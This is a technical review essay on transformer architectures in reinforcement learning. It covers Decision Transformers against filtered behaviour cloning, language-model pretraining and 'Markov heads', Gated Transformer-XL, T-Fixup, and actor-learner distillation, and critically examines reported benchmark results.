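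Chen and colleagues had already tried this idea in their 2021 paper, where cloning the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7 on a set of robot tasks and the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1. They objected that choosing the right percentage requires running the agent in the environment. Omori and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using 10% throughout, and they don't need to choose a percentage where episodes simply succeed or fail.

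Filtering has some of the same weaknesses as the Decision Transformer. It keeps episodes that succeeded by luck, and it cannot join parts of different recordings as CQL can. It also produces an agent with only one level of skill, so getting another level requires filtering the data differently and retraining.

### Memory, images and many tasks

Omori and colleagues limit their final question to robots that receive their state directly as numbers. A feed-forward network that receives only the current observation can do no better than chance at the end of a T-maze, however well its training data is filtered.

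*Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues, 2023) tested such networks on POPGym, a collection of 48 partially observable tasks. The paper's own agent, RATE, splits an episode into segments and passes a few memory tokens from each segment to the next. The scores below appear to be totals over the tasks in each group, because the two groups' scores add up to the paper's overall score.

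| Agent | 33 memory tasks | 15 reactive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −14.6 | 2.3 |
| Cloning, feed-forward network | −11.9 | 5.1 |
| Decision Transformer | −3.5 | 9.3 |
| Cloning, LSTM | −0.2 | 9.1 |
| RATE | 0.5 | 9.1 |

The feed-forward network did little better than random on the memory tasks, but an LSTM trained by ordinary cloning did better than the Decision Transformer, so simpler models are still competitive on these tasks if they have a memory. However, when Cherepanov and colleagues trained the LSTM on T-mazes of 600 steps or more, it chose the correct turn only about half the time, while the Decision Transformer could learn from long mazes if they fitted in its context window.

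Both kinds of network do poorly on harder memory tasks. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) introduces 32 tasks in which a robot arm works from camera images and must remember, for instance, which cup hides a ball. Each agent learned from 1,000 successful episodes per task, so the data was already filtered. Neither the transformers nor the feed-forward agents solved most of the tasks, and none solved those that require remembering a sequence or several things at once.

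On Atari, cloning only the best 10% of the data worked badly. Chen and colleagues report scores of 28.5 in Breakout and 2.5 in Pong, compared with 267.5 and 106.1 for the Decision Transformer. The clone used the same transformer architecture but had only 50,000 steps to train on, so the gap comes from discarding scarce data rather than from attention. They also found that cloning with a one-step feed-forward network worked worse than with a transformer, but that test changed the length of the history as well as the network.

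None of these comparisons trained one network on many tasks. Bhargava and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models did better, including a study of Decision Transformers that play many Atari games. In their own tests on four games, adding data helped more reliably than adding parameters. A small feed-forward network that matches a transformer on one robot may not match it when controlling fifty.

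### A later comparison on a simulated ant

*A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Caunhye and Jeewa, 2025) tests the Decision Transformer against CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), a value-based method that avoids estimating the value of untried actions. The comparison used four sets of recordings of a simulated four-legged robot. With dense rewards, the average scores were 97.2 for the Decision Transformer, 105.4 for CQL and 110.6 for IQL. With sparse rewards, they were 98.5, 96.9 and 83.3, in the same order. Training took 7.5 hours for the Decision Transformer, 5 for CQL and 2 for IQL.

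Caunhye and Jeewa conclude that the Decision Transformer is less sensitive to how often rewards arrive. Its average score hardly changed, but sparse rewards lowered its score on the medium-replay recordings from 88.1 to 66.3. On the medium-expert recordings, they raised it from 90.2 to 120.6, well above CQL's 103.4.

The study's sparse reward is 1 for the best quarter of the episodes and 0 for the rest, which is the same information a filter uses. The Decision Transformer's best result may therefore come from the good episodes being labelled. Filtered cloning on that quarter would be the obvious test, but the study doesn't include it. The comparison supports using IQL when rewards are dense, at least on this robot, but doesn't show whether a transformer is worth its longer training when rewards are sparse.

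### What a tie means for attention maps

If a network without attention scores as well as a Decision Transformer, a high score is not evidence that attention to the past was necessary. A particular Decision Transformer may still use its history, since a network can rely on information that the task doesn't require. Determining whether it does requires intervening on that network.

On Key-to-Door, Chen and colleagues cloned a policy from the successful episodes alone, and it succeeded 95.1% of the time, about as often as the Decision Transformer. They don't specify which network the clone used, so it may have had attention too. Even so, knowing which episodes succeeded is enough to explain why the Decision Transformer did so much better than CQL on this task. The map showing the Decision Transformer's attention to the key and the door adds nothing to that explanation, and readers could mistake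 that attention for the cause of the advantage.

On the robot arm, the Decision Transformer could attend to only one return token and one state token when it chose an action. An attention map could show how it divided its attention between the two, but earlier timesteps could not have contributed to its success.

An explanation based on attention is more plausible where agents without memory fail. In the T-maze, Cherepanov and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer attended to the clue when the clue was within its window. It solved every maze of 90 steps, but at 480 steps it was correct only half the time. They also replaced RATE's memory tokens with random noise. The agent still walked to the junction but turned the correct way only half the time, so the tokens carried the clue and the rest of the network controlled the walking.

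## Starting from a pretrained language model

While some researchers were replacing the Decision Transformer with smaller networks, others started from GPT-2, which is about 144 times as large as the Decision Transformer and had already learned to predict text. The robots don't read or write text, so this differs from using reinforcement learning to improve a language model's answers. The method shortened training and worked with far fewer recordings in some tests, but later experiments cast doubt on how much of the benefit comes from language.

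### From text to robot states

In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) kept GPT-2's 12 transformer layers but replaced its input layers with ones that take returns, states and actions instead of text, and its output layer with one that predicts actions. They then trained the whole network on recorded episodes, like any other Decision Transformer. They also pretrained ChibiT, a small model the same size as the Decision Transformer (three layers with one attention head each), on Wikipedia articles.

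On the nine walking-robot datasets, the average score rose from 74.7 for the Decision Transformer to 78.3 for ChibiT and 80.1 for GPT-2. Reid and colleagues also measured how long each agent took to come within two points of its best score on the medium-expert recordings:

| Robot | Decision Transformer | ChibiT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3 h 14 min | 43 min | 1 h 27 min |
| Halfcheetah | 3 h 23 min | 48 min | 1 h 32 min |
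| Hopper | 2 h 47 min | 36 min | 1 h 2 min |

The paper claims a speed-up of three to six times. In this table, the speed-up is 4.2 to 4.6 times for ChibiT and 2.2 to 2.7 times for GPT-2. Part of it could come from the software, because the Decision Transformer ran on its original code and the other two on a new implementation. The times also leave out pretraining. ChibiT's took six hours, apparently on four GPUs, and each robot task then saved about two and a half hours on one GPU, so it would take roughly ten tasks to save as much GPU time as the pretraining used. GPT-2 needs no new pretraining because its weights are free to download, but it is a larger network and needs more computation for every action.

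ChibiT's pretrained transformer layers needed further training to work well. When Reid and colleagues froze them and trained only the input and output layers, the hopper-medium score fell from 82.1 to 57.7.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried a compromise between freezing the network and retraining all of it. Their agent, LaMo, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each pretrained query, key and value matrix W₀ fixed and adds a trainable correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but with an inner dimension of 8, B and A together have only 12,288. LaMo trains 0.7% of the transformer's parameters. It also uses small feed-forward networks at the input and output, and it can continue to train on text prediction, which helped mainly in a simulated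 kitchen.

LaMo's advantage was largest when there were few recordings. These are its scores on the medium datasets with 1% of the data and with all of it:

| Robot and share of data | LaMo | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1% | 74.5 | 38.9 | 69.7 | 65.3 |
| Walker, 100% | 73.3 | 70.2 | 81.1 | 57.5 |
| Hopper, 1% | 52.0 | 41.9 | 39.8 | 50.0 |
| Hopper, 100% | 74.1 | 60.9 | 61.6 | 47.8 |
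| Halfcheetah, 1% | 40.6 | 29.6 | 41.9 | 37.2 |
| Halfcheetah, 100% | 42.5 | 42.6 | 46.7 | 42.2 |

LaMo trained on 1% of the walker data did better than a Decision Transformer trained on all of it. This is a large reduction in data, but the comparison overstates it, because each medium dataset records a single policy, which a network can copy from few examples. Plain behaviour cloning also did far better than the Decision Transformer on 1% of the walker data. LaMo had a clearer lead over all the other methods on tasks with sparse rewards, where it averaged 47.9 on the full datasets, against 36.5 for the Decision Transformer and 35.4 for the best value-based method.

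### How much depends on language

Shi and colleagues also reran Reid and colleagues' method. It scored slightly higher than the Decision Transformer on the walking robots (61.6 to 57.9) but much lower on three Atari games (78.2 to 182.6). Shi's team averaged scores from the end of training, whereas Reid's team had stopped training early.

*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a larger test, with 20 training runs for each of 12 datasets. Averaged over the last evaluations, the Decision Transformer scored 67.7 without pretraining and 69.9 after pretraining on Wikipedia. On hopper-medium, where Reid and colleagues had reported a gain of 14.5 points for ChibiT, it scored 58.2 without pretraining and 58.4 with it.

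Pretraining on meaningless data worked better than pretraining on Wikipedia. The experimenters generated sequences from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next item depends only on the current one. The chain had 100 numbered states, with random probabilities for moving between them. A transformer pretrained to predict these sequences averaged 73.6 on the robots, and its pretraining used only 3% of the computation needed for Wikipedia. Longer dependencies did not help: the average was 71.8 when each item depended on the previous five. Even sequences of independent random numbers gave better results than Wikipedia.

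Synthetic pretraining also improved CQL, whose value network is a feed-forward network without attention. So at least some of the benefit must come from something other than learned attention, perhaps from starting weights that are easier to train.

Language may still help a larger network. When Shi and colleagues pretrained GPT-2's architecture on Wikipedia text in shuffled order, the agent could compete with the Decision Transformer but fell short of LaMo on some tasks. Some types of pretraining data can also hurt performance. Reid and colleagues started one agent from ImageGPT, a transformer trained to predict image pixels, and it averaged only 3.7 on the walking robots.

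### Training with one time step

Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, compared the insides of these networks before and after fine-tuning. Most of GPT-2's parameters hardly changed, so whatever helped the agent might already have been in them. ImageGPT's parameters also changed little, but Takagi found a possible fault in its training. A few parameters in its first normalisation layer produced such large gradients that the usual limit on gradient size repeatedly reduced them, which left less useful information for the rest of the network.

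Takagi then cut the history to a single time step. On hopper-medium, the agent that started from GPT-2 scored 83.7, while the same architecture with random starting weights scored −0.2, no better than acting at random. Takagi concluded that language pretraining supplies "context-like information", which the agent can use in place of a real history.

A simpler explanation is that the random network failed to train. Controlling the hopper doesn't require a history, and Bhargava and colleagues later found that a one-step window was enough for Decision Transformers on the walking robots. The two starting points also made almost no difference on the halfcheetah (47.7 and 49.0) or the walker (69.0 and 69.1), and Takagi used only one random seed. In a follow-up experiment, replacing any single layer of the random network except the second with its pretrained counterpart made the network learn the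 hopper task faster. This fits the idea that pretrained weights make a deep network easier to train at least as well as the idea that they store something like context.

### Markov heads

Reid and colleagues had also plotted attention maps for the hopper. In GPT-2's last layer, most of the attention went to the first return tokens, which they took as a sign that the agent relied more on its target. But these maps averaged all the heads in a layer, so they could hide differences between heads.

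Zhao and colleagues examined the 12 heads of the first layer separately. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 agent on hopper-medium, set one head's output to zero and measured how far the predicted action moved:

importance of head i = ‖ã − ã₋ᵢ‖.

Here ã is the normal action and ã₋ᵢ is the action without head i. If removing a head changes the forces on the hopper's three joints from (0.5, 0.2, −0.1) to (0.2, 0.6, −0.1), its importance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. This measures how much a head affects the action, but not whether the hopper would fall without it.

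The most important heads turned out to share a pattern in their weights. A head scores token j for token i by calculating x_i A x_jᵀ and dividing by the usual square root, where x_i and x_j are the tokens' vectors and A = W_q W_kᵀ is the product of the head's query and key matrices. Zhao and colleagues call it a Markov head if A meets two conditions:

- every number on the diagonal of A is positive
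- the average size of the diagonal numbers is more than r times the average size of the others, with r set to 8

Heads 1, 5 and 10 met both conditions. Heads 3 and 4 met only the first, and the other seven met neither.

The matrix with rows (4, 0.2, −0.3), (0.1, 5, 0.4) and (−0.2, 0.3, 3) qualifies, because its diagonal numbers have an average size of 4 and the other six have an average size of 0.25, which gives a ratio of 16. If the 3 were −3, the ratio would be the same but the matrix would fail the first condition.

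Now let the newest token be (1, 1, −1) and an earlier one (1, −1, 1). The newest token's score is 12.1 for itself and −3.5 for the earlier token. After division by √3 and the softmax, the newest token gives itself 99.99% of the attention. But the head gives more attention to similar tokens, so if the earlier token were (1, 1, −0.8), it would receive 42%.

The first theorem in the paper explains why such heads focus on the newest token from the start. The new input layers begin with random weights. If the numbers in the tokens' vectors are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a token's average score for itself is the sum of the diagonal, and its average score for any other token is 0. But consecutive states of a walking robot are not independent, and training also changes the input layers, so the theorem is weak evidence about a finished agent. The paper's attention maps are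 better evidence. They show a Markov head concentrating on the newest token, which is the current state when the agent is about to act, both before and after fine-tuning. Decision Transformers trained from scratch begin with scattered attention, so this early focus on the current state could explain why GPT-2 agents learn to walk faster.

### The threshold of 8

Zhao and colleagues derive r from the condition

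eᵐ / (eᵐ + (d − 1)eⁿ) ≥ 0.5,

where m is the average size of the diagonal numbers, n is that of the others, and d is the number of dimensions. They solve this as r > ln(d − 1) + 1. With their value of d = 64, the result is 5.1. GPT-2's token vectors actually have 768 numbers, and 64 is the size of each head's queries and keys. With d = 768 the formula gives 7.6, which may be where the 8 came from.

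The derivation doesn't carry over to attention, because it applies the softmax to the dimensions of a vector, whereas an attention head applies it to tokens. The solution is also correct only when n = 1, but the paper puts n at about 0.01. With that value and d = 64, the same inequality would require a ratio of about 415.

No fixed ratio can guarantee focused attention, because the softmax depends on the size of the scores. Dividing every number in the small matrix by 100 leaves the ratio at 16, but the newest token's share in the first example falls from 99.99% to 52%. For N tokens with random vectors, a more suitable condition for giving the newest token half the attention is roughly

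(sum of the diagonal) / √64 > ln(N − 1).

An agent with a window of 20 steps has 59 tokens when it chooses an action, so the left side has to exceed 4.1. If the diagonal numbers average 8 × 0.01 = 0.08, their sum over 768 dimensions is 61 and the left side is 7.7. So heads 1, 5 and 10 probably pass this test, but they pass it because of the size of their weights and the number of dimensions.

### Whether fine-tuning can change a Markov head

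The paper's abstract states that fine-tuning cannot change this extreme attention, and a remark after the second theorem adds that Markov heads "can never be switched" to the other kind. The theorem itself covers only a limited number of training steps K:

K < min{ ρ/(r + 1) · n/(η₀B), A_ii/(η₀B) }.

ρ is the amount by which the head's ratio exceeds r at the start, η₀ is the highest learning rate, and B is the largest gradient. The second term has to hold for every diagonal number A_ii and keeps them all positive.

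Zhao and colleagues give a learning rate of about 10⁻⁴ and gradients of about 10⁻⁶, so each step changes a number in A by at most 10⁻¹⁰. For a head that starts with a ratio of 9, ρ is 1 and the limit is

(1/9) · 10⁻²/10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 11 million steps,

provided that no diagonal number is below about 0.001. Fine-tuning took 100,000 steps, so on these figures the guarantee would last more than 100 times as long as needed. That is still a finite number, and the theorem leaves open what happens after it.

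A bigger problem is that the agents were trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so each step is roughly as large as the learning rate, however small the gradient. With steps of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻¹⁰, the limit drops from 11 million steps to 11. This is a worst case in which every step pushes in the same direction, and it treats A as if training changed it directly. Real heads should last much longer, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

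The measurements are more convincing than the proof. The same three heads, and no others, met the definition of a Markov head before and after fine-tuning. This agrees with Takagi's finding that GPT-2's parameters barely change. The measurements support the narrower claim that ordinary fine-tuning of this model left its Markov heads in place.

### Walking robots and mazes

An attention head that concentrates on the current state should suit a walking robot. But Zhao and colleagues expected it to hurt performance in PointMaze, where a point must reach a goal and observes only its own position and the goal's, not the walls.

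Their remedy is a mixture of attention. A small added layer looks at the input and gives each head a weight G_i, and the layer's output becomes

y = Σ G_i · Head_i.

The weights add up to 1, so the agent can give the Markov heads less weight in a maze and more on a walking robot. Weighting the heads this way adds about 3% to the number of parameters. In the table, the walking score is the average over the nine datasets, and the maze columns give the number of steps to the goal (fewer is better).

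| Agent | Walking robots | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 74.6 | 58.0 | 134.0 | 162.0 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 79.3 | 54.3 | 236.3 | 288.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 75.3 | 56.3 | 158.7 | 195.3 |
| GPT-2 agent | 77.9 | 59.0 | 188.0 | 257.3 |
| GPT-2 agent with mixture | 79.0 | 55.0 | 146.3 | 203.0 |

The GPT-2 agent beat the Decision Transformer on the walking robots, mainly because of a 10.5-point gain on hopper-medium, but took 62 more steps in the large maze. The mixture eliminated most of those extra steps. Adding the same mixture to a Decision Transformer trained from scratch did not help on the walking robots and made it slower in the large maze, so the mixture seems to correct a problem specific to GPT-2's attention heads.

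The learned weights changed in the expected direction. If all 12 heads counted equally, the three Markov heads would have a combined weight of 0.25. With a window of 50 steps, their combined weight was 0.44 on the hopper and 0.17 in the large maze. A longer window also improved results in the mazes. Lengthening it from 10 to 50 steps shortened the route through the large maze from 236 steps to 203.

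Zhao and colleagues also tried something close to an intervention on the walking robots. They added a penalty to the loss that reduced the Markov heads' combined weight on the hopper from 0.488 to 0.184. The hopper-medium score fell from 77.4 to 70.8, and the average over all nine datasets fell from 79.0 to 75.8, almost back to the Decision Transformer's level. This is good evidence that these heads help the agent in walking tasks.

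They did not test the penalty in the mazes, where it would have been most informative. If Markov heads cause the long routes, suppressing them there should shorten the routes. But the CQL results suggest that the GPT-2 agent's trouble may have more to do with combining parts of different recordings than with a short memory. CQL normally acts on the current observation alone, yet it found the shortest routes in the medium and large mazes. A policy can learn where the walls are during training, so it doesn't have to work this out from its recent path. CQL's value function also makes it possible to combine parts of different recordings.

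It is also unclear how common Markov heads are. Zhao and colleagues found none in GPT-J, another model trained to predict the next piece of text, or in the text encoder of CLIP, which learns to match captions with images. Agents that started from these two models averaged 75.7 and 75.5 on the walking robots, about the same as the Decision Transformer. This fits their account, but the models also differ in many other ways. Pretraining on the random sequences helped too, which is harder to reconcile with their account. When each number is independent of everything before it, attending to the newest token doesn't help a network predict the next one. Markov heads probably explain part of GPT-2's advantage on walking robots, but pretraining must also help in other ways.

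### Pretraining on episodes without rewards

Recorded behaviour is a more direct source of pretraining data. Episodes are often easier to collect than rewards, which require someone to define the task and score each step. Agarwal and colleagues' survey describes a method that first trains a Decision Transformer on a large set of episodes with the reward tokens masked. For example, "return 7, state, action" becomes "blank, state, action", so this stage amounts to behaviour cloning with memory of earlier steps. The network is then fine-tuned on a smaller set of episodes with rewards, where it learns which of its behaviours lead to high returns. The survey gives no figure for how many reward labels this saves.

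Masking, however, blends different behaviours. If the recorded player turned left at a junction in 80 episodes and right in 20, the network learns to turn left 80% of the time, and nothing marks the two choices as separate plans. *Future-conditioned Unsupervised Pretraining for Decision Transformer* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) separates these plans by replacing the return with a vector z that summarises what happens next. During pretraining, an encoder computes z from the steps that follow, and the network predicts the action from the past and z. Another part of the model learns which values of z are likely in each state.

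Rewards enter only when the agent starts to practise in the environment. It then learns to predict the return R̂ that each future z would bring, and Bayes' rule combines the two predictions:

p(z | R̂, s) ∝ p(z | s) · p(R̂ | z, s).

Suppose that at the junction, a right turn leads to a return of 1 with probability 0.9, and a left turn does so with probability 0.1. The products are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for right and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for left, so with a target of 1 the agent would turn right 69% of the time. In practice, Xie and colleagues sample a batch of possible futures and take the one with the highest predicted return. Their agent matched or beat one that had received rewards during pretraining, especially when the recordings showed poor play. Their method needs no reward labels for the recordings, but the agent must collect new experience to learn what the rewards are.

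*Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2022) reduced the need for action labels, though every episode still needed its rewards. As in the training of VPT, a network learned from episodes with recorded actions to infer the actions missing from the others. Some offline methods then did as well as with complete data, even when only 10% of the episodes had recorded actions and those episodes were poor.

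## Gated transformers and distillation for agents that learn online

Most Decision Transformers and their replacements learned from recorded experience. An agent that learns online starts with a poor policy and must learn from the experience that policy produces. Standard transformers often failed under these conditions. Researchers first changed the network so that it would train, then looked for ways to avoid running it at every step.

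### Why standard transformers failed

Transformers are hard to train stably even in supervised learning, so engineers usually start with a very small learning rate and raise it gradually, a practice called warm-up. Melo (2022), in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, gives two reasons for the instability. Early in training, the Adam optimiser's estimates of typical gradient size are so unreliable that some updates are far too large. Layer normalisation can also destabilise training, because the gradient passing back through it depends on the size of its input.

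A bad early update does more harm when the agent collects its own data, because a ruined policy produces episodes with little to learn from. Melo's example is a simulated half-cheetah that falls over and then explores from the ground. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier attempt in which transformers could not solve even simple bandit tasks, where the agent only has to find the best of a few options by trying them.

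### The Gated Transformer-XL

Parisotto and colleagues started from Transformer-XL, a language model that stores each layer's vectors for past tokens so that later tokens can attend to them. They made two changes to its layers. Let x be the vector that enters an attention or feed-forward step, and f the step itself. The standard version normalises after adding the result to x:

LayerNorm(x + f(x)).

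The first change moves the normalisation to the input of f, so that x itself passes through unaltered:

x + ReLU(f(LayerNorm(x))),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If f produces values near zero at the start of training, the current observation reaches the output almost unchanged. The agent can then learn to react to what it sees before it learns to use its memory. Parisotto and colleagues suspect that this is why the change helps, since an agent has to learn to walk before it can usefully remember where it has walked.

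The second change replaces the addition with a gate, borrowed from a recurrent network called the gated recurrent unit (GRU). With y as the output of the attention or feed-forward step after the ReLU, the gate computes

r = σ(W_r y + U_r x)

z = σ(W_z y + U_z x − b)

h = tanh(W_g y + U_g(r ⊙ x))

g(x, y) = (1 − z) ⊙ x + z ⊙ h.

The W and U matrices are learned, σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. The vector z controls how much of x is replaced with the new content h, and r controls how much of x is used to compute h.

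The bias b starts at 2, which keeps the gate mostly closed to new content. If the matrix products are near zero at first, z is σ(−2) ≈ 0.12, and each gate passes on 88% of x. A four-layer network has eight gates, so about 36% of the original vector reaches the output. With b = 0, each gate would pass on half, and about 0.4% would reach the output. Parisotto and colleagues compared these two settings in a four-layer network, and the agents with b = 2 learned much faster.

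They tested the full design, the Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL), on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D environments. A score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a human. They also trained 25 agents of each main type, with varied settings, to find an apple in a maze and return to it from random places. The last column shows how many of these runs had a training loss that grew without limit.

| Network | Parameters | DMLab-30 score | Maze runs that diverged |
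|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9.25 million | 99.3 | 0 |
| Transformer-XL | 28.6 million | 5.0 | 0 |
| Normalisation moved, no gate | 28.6 million | 107.0 | 4 |
| Normalisation moved, simpler output gate | 34.9 million | 112.8 | 3 |
| GTrXL with GRU gate | 66.4 million | 117.6 | 0 |
| Smaller GTrXL with GRU gate | 22.4 million | 111.5 | not reported |

Moving the normalisation raised the score from 5.0 to 107.0, which is most of the improvement. The gate adds another 10.6 points, but part of that comes from the extra parameters, since the smaller GTrXL is only 4.5 points ahead of the ungated network. The gate's clearest benefit is stopping the training runs from diverging. The standard Transformer-XL never diverged in the maze, but it learned almost nothing on DMLab-30, so the "instability" of transformers covers both divergence and failure to learn.

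The comparison with the LSTM is less controlled because even the smaller GTrXL has more than twice as many parameters, so size may explain some of its lead. But the GTrXL's advantage was large on the levels that need memory and slight on the others, which suggests better memory was at least part of the reason. In Numpad, where a simulated robot has to discover and repeat a hidden sequence of pads, an LSTM trained for twice as long still did worse than the GTrXL.

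The GTrXL made training reliable, but training still took a long time, with all the DMLab-30 agents trained for 10 billion environment steps. The design is still in use. *Multi-Phase Spacecraft Trajectory Optimization via Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version with a simpler gate and describes a typical memory of 32 to 128 time steps.

### T-Fixup

Melo left the transformer's architecture alone and changed only its starting weights. The method, T-Fixup, comes from supervised learning, where Huang and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to make both warm-up and layer normalisation unnecessary. It draws the starting weights from standard random distributions and then multiplies the matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks by

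0.67 · N^(−1/4),

where N is the number of layers. The factor is 0.47 for four layers and 0.36 for twelve. Smaller weights in deeper networks limit how far the first updates can change the output. This matters in reinforcement learning because the learning rate also affects how the agent explores, so a warm-up schedule can interfere with exploration.

Melo's agent had to work out from its recent experience which of many related tasks it was facing. T-Fixup was crucial when a half-cheetah had to run at a target speed that it could infer only from its rewards, but it made no difference when a robot arm had to reach an unknown point. The arm's reward depends on its distance from the target, so even random movements are informative, whereas the cheetah has to learn to run before it can tell much about the target speed from its rewards. This fits Melo's explanation that early instability harms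 training through its effect on exploration, although the comparison covered only two tasks with three training runs each.

With T-Fixup, even a 12-layer network trained stably, but it learned the cheetah task more slowly than networks with four or eight layers. The cheetah agent learned fastest with a history of five past steps, and longer histories slowed learning without changing final performance. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still describes transformers as often unstable early in training. Its listed remedies include T-Fixup and off-policy learning, in which the agent also trains on experience from other policies.

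### Fewer steps but more hours

A transformer that trains reliably can still be slow. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Efficient Transformers in Reinforcement Learning Using Actor-Learner Distillation*, measured this in I-Maze, a grid shaped like a capital I. The agent starts at the top left and must remember the colour of a tile at the top right, which shows which of the two bottom corners holds the reward. A four-layer GTrXL solved the maze in far fewer environment steps than a small LSTM, but took more hours.

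The delay came from how large experiments divide the work. Many copies of the policy, called actors, play on ordinary processors and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the weights on a graphics processor. The learner can process many recorded steps at once, but an actor has to act one step at a time because each observation depends on the previous action. Each actor collected experience more than 15 times more slowly with the GTrXL than with the LSTM, so the learner was idle most of the time.

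Adding more actors would help, but it would require more processors and would not make inference fast enough for a robot whose onboard computer has to choose each action within a few milliseconds. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov wanted a method in which the large network never has to act, even during training.

### Training the learner and the actor together

Their solution, Actor-Learner Distillation, trains two networks at once. A GTrXL, the learner model, learns from rewards but never plays. A small LSTM, the actor model, does all the playing and learns by copying the GTrXL. The data pass through the system in this order:

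1. Thirty actors play with copies of the LSTM and send off their experience in stretches of 20 steps.
2. A queue collects these stretches into batches of 64.
3. A process called the learner runner feeds each batch through the GTrXL, which gives its own action probabilities and value estimates for every step. One batch contains 1,280 steps, which the GTrXL can process together.
4. The learner uses the batch to update the GTrXL by reinforcement learning.
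5. A replay store keeps the same batch, along with the GTrXL's outputs.
6. Eight distillation processes draw batches from the store, train the LSTM to match those outputs and send the new weights back to the actors.

The LSTM's main loss compares the two policies:

L_π = average of Σ π_A(a | s) · log(π_A(a | s) / π_L(a | s)).

Here π_A is the actor model's policy, π_L is the learner model's, and the sum covers all actions a. If the GTrXL assigns 90% probability to a left turn and 10% to a right turn, while the LSTM assigns 50% to each, the loss is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. If the LSTM then moves to 80% for the left turn, the loss falls to 0.04. The loss also pulls the GTrXL slightly towards the LSTM, which made training smoother and should help keep the GTrXL close to the policy that produces its data.

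A second loss makes the LSTM predict the GTrXL's value estimates:

L_V = average of ½(V_L − V_A)².

If the GTrXL predicts a return of 0.9 and the LSTM predicts 0.5, the value loss is 0.08. Training the LSTM to predict the value helps it learn to track whatever determines the reward. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two losses. Adding the value loss improved the results slightly.

The most important setting was the number of LSTM training steps per GTrXL training step. In a test with fixed ratios, a higher ratio reduced the experience needed, until the benefit levelled off at about ten to one. With one distillation process, a ratio this high slowed the system down, so Parisotto and Salakhutdinov ran several processes that updated the same weights without waiting for one another.

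### Results and the asymmetric control

In a 9-by-9 I-Maze, the distilled LSTM needed far fewer environment steps than an LSTM trained directly on rewards, and it learned in fewer hours than any other agent in the comparison. But total computation may well be higher than for the LSTM alone, because the system also trains a transformer and makes many extra updates.

To test whether any use of a transformer during training would have helped, Parisotto and Salakhutdinov trained an asymmetric actor-critic, in which a small LSTM chooses the actions and a separate transformer estimates the values. This agent uses the same two architectures as the distilled one and is about as fast, because only the policy has to run on the actors. But its LSTM learns from rewards and never copies a transformer's policy.

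In a larger, 15-by-15 maze, the plain LSTM and the asymmetric agent stayed near the 50% success rate of guessing for most of their 10 million steps, while the GTrXL and the distilled LSTM soon exceeded it. An LSTM of this size can therefore represent the solution but has trouble finding it from rewards alone.

The control does not show why copying works so well, because the distilled LSTM also trains on each piece of experience many more times than the asymmetric agent's LSTM does. Using a second LSTM as the learner model would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra updates rather than the transformer. The results may also slightly favour the distilled agent, because it had more settings to tune and each reported result is for the best setting over three training runs.

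In Meta-Fetch, a harder task, the agent has to collect four identical-looking objects in a hidden order. A wrong choice resets the sequence, so the agent has to remember where the objects are and which orders it has tried. The distilled LSTM learned almost as efficiently as the GTrXL at first but later fell behind. It still did much better than the other two LSTM agents. The plain LSTM's return kept rising while the share of episodes in which it completed the sequence fell, so it was apparently getting faster at the easier layouts without learning to solve the rest. Both measures rose for the distilled LSTM.

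### Whose attention map it is

After distillation, the agent acts with an LSTM, which has no attention weights. An attention map can still be drawn for the GTrXL, and in I-Maze it might show a strong link from the last junction to the coloured tile. But because the LSTM took all the actions, the GTrXL's map could at most help explain the outputs that the LSTM was trained to match.

The GTrXL's attention map would not explain the LSTM's behaviour even if the two policies agreed perfectly. The GTrXL can look up the colour when it needs it, whereas the LSTM has to carry the colour in its state down the corridor. If the LSTM turned the wrong way because it had lost the colour halfway, the GTrXL's map would not show this. In Meta-Fetch, the two networks did not even perform equally well by the end of training.

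The LSTM needs its own tests, such as probing its state for the colour or patching in the state from a run with the other colour. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov were interested in speed and ran neither test.

### Letting the small network teach first

*Accelerating Transformers in Online RL* (Zelezetsky, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) reverses the direction of copying. A small network, called the accelerator, first learns from rewards, and the transformer then learns to imitate it from fresh experience. While imitating, the transformer never quite reached the accelerator's level. The transformer then takes over and continues to learn from its own actions, with help from the accelerator's value function.

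In an image-based task where a robot arm has to pull a cube, the transformer reached a near-perfect success rate eight or ten hours earlier than one trained from scratch (the paper gives both figures). The paper describes this as cutting training time by up to half. The size of the saving is uncertain because the robot-arm results come from a single training run per method, although each run used 50 copies of the environment.

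There is stronger evidence that pretraining lets transformers learn from fewer stored observations. Agents of this type usually keep about a million past observations to train on. On three simulated robots, with 30 runs each, the pretrained transformers learned well with 20,000, while transformers trained from scratch failed with that many. Storing fewer observations saves memory, which is especially useful when they are images.

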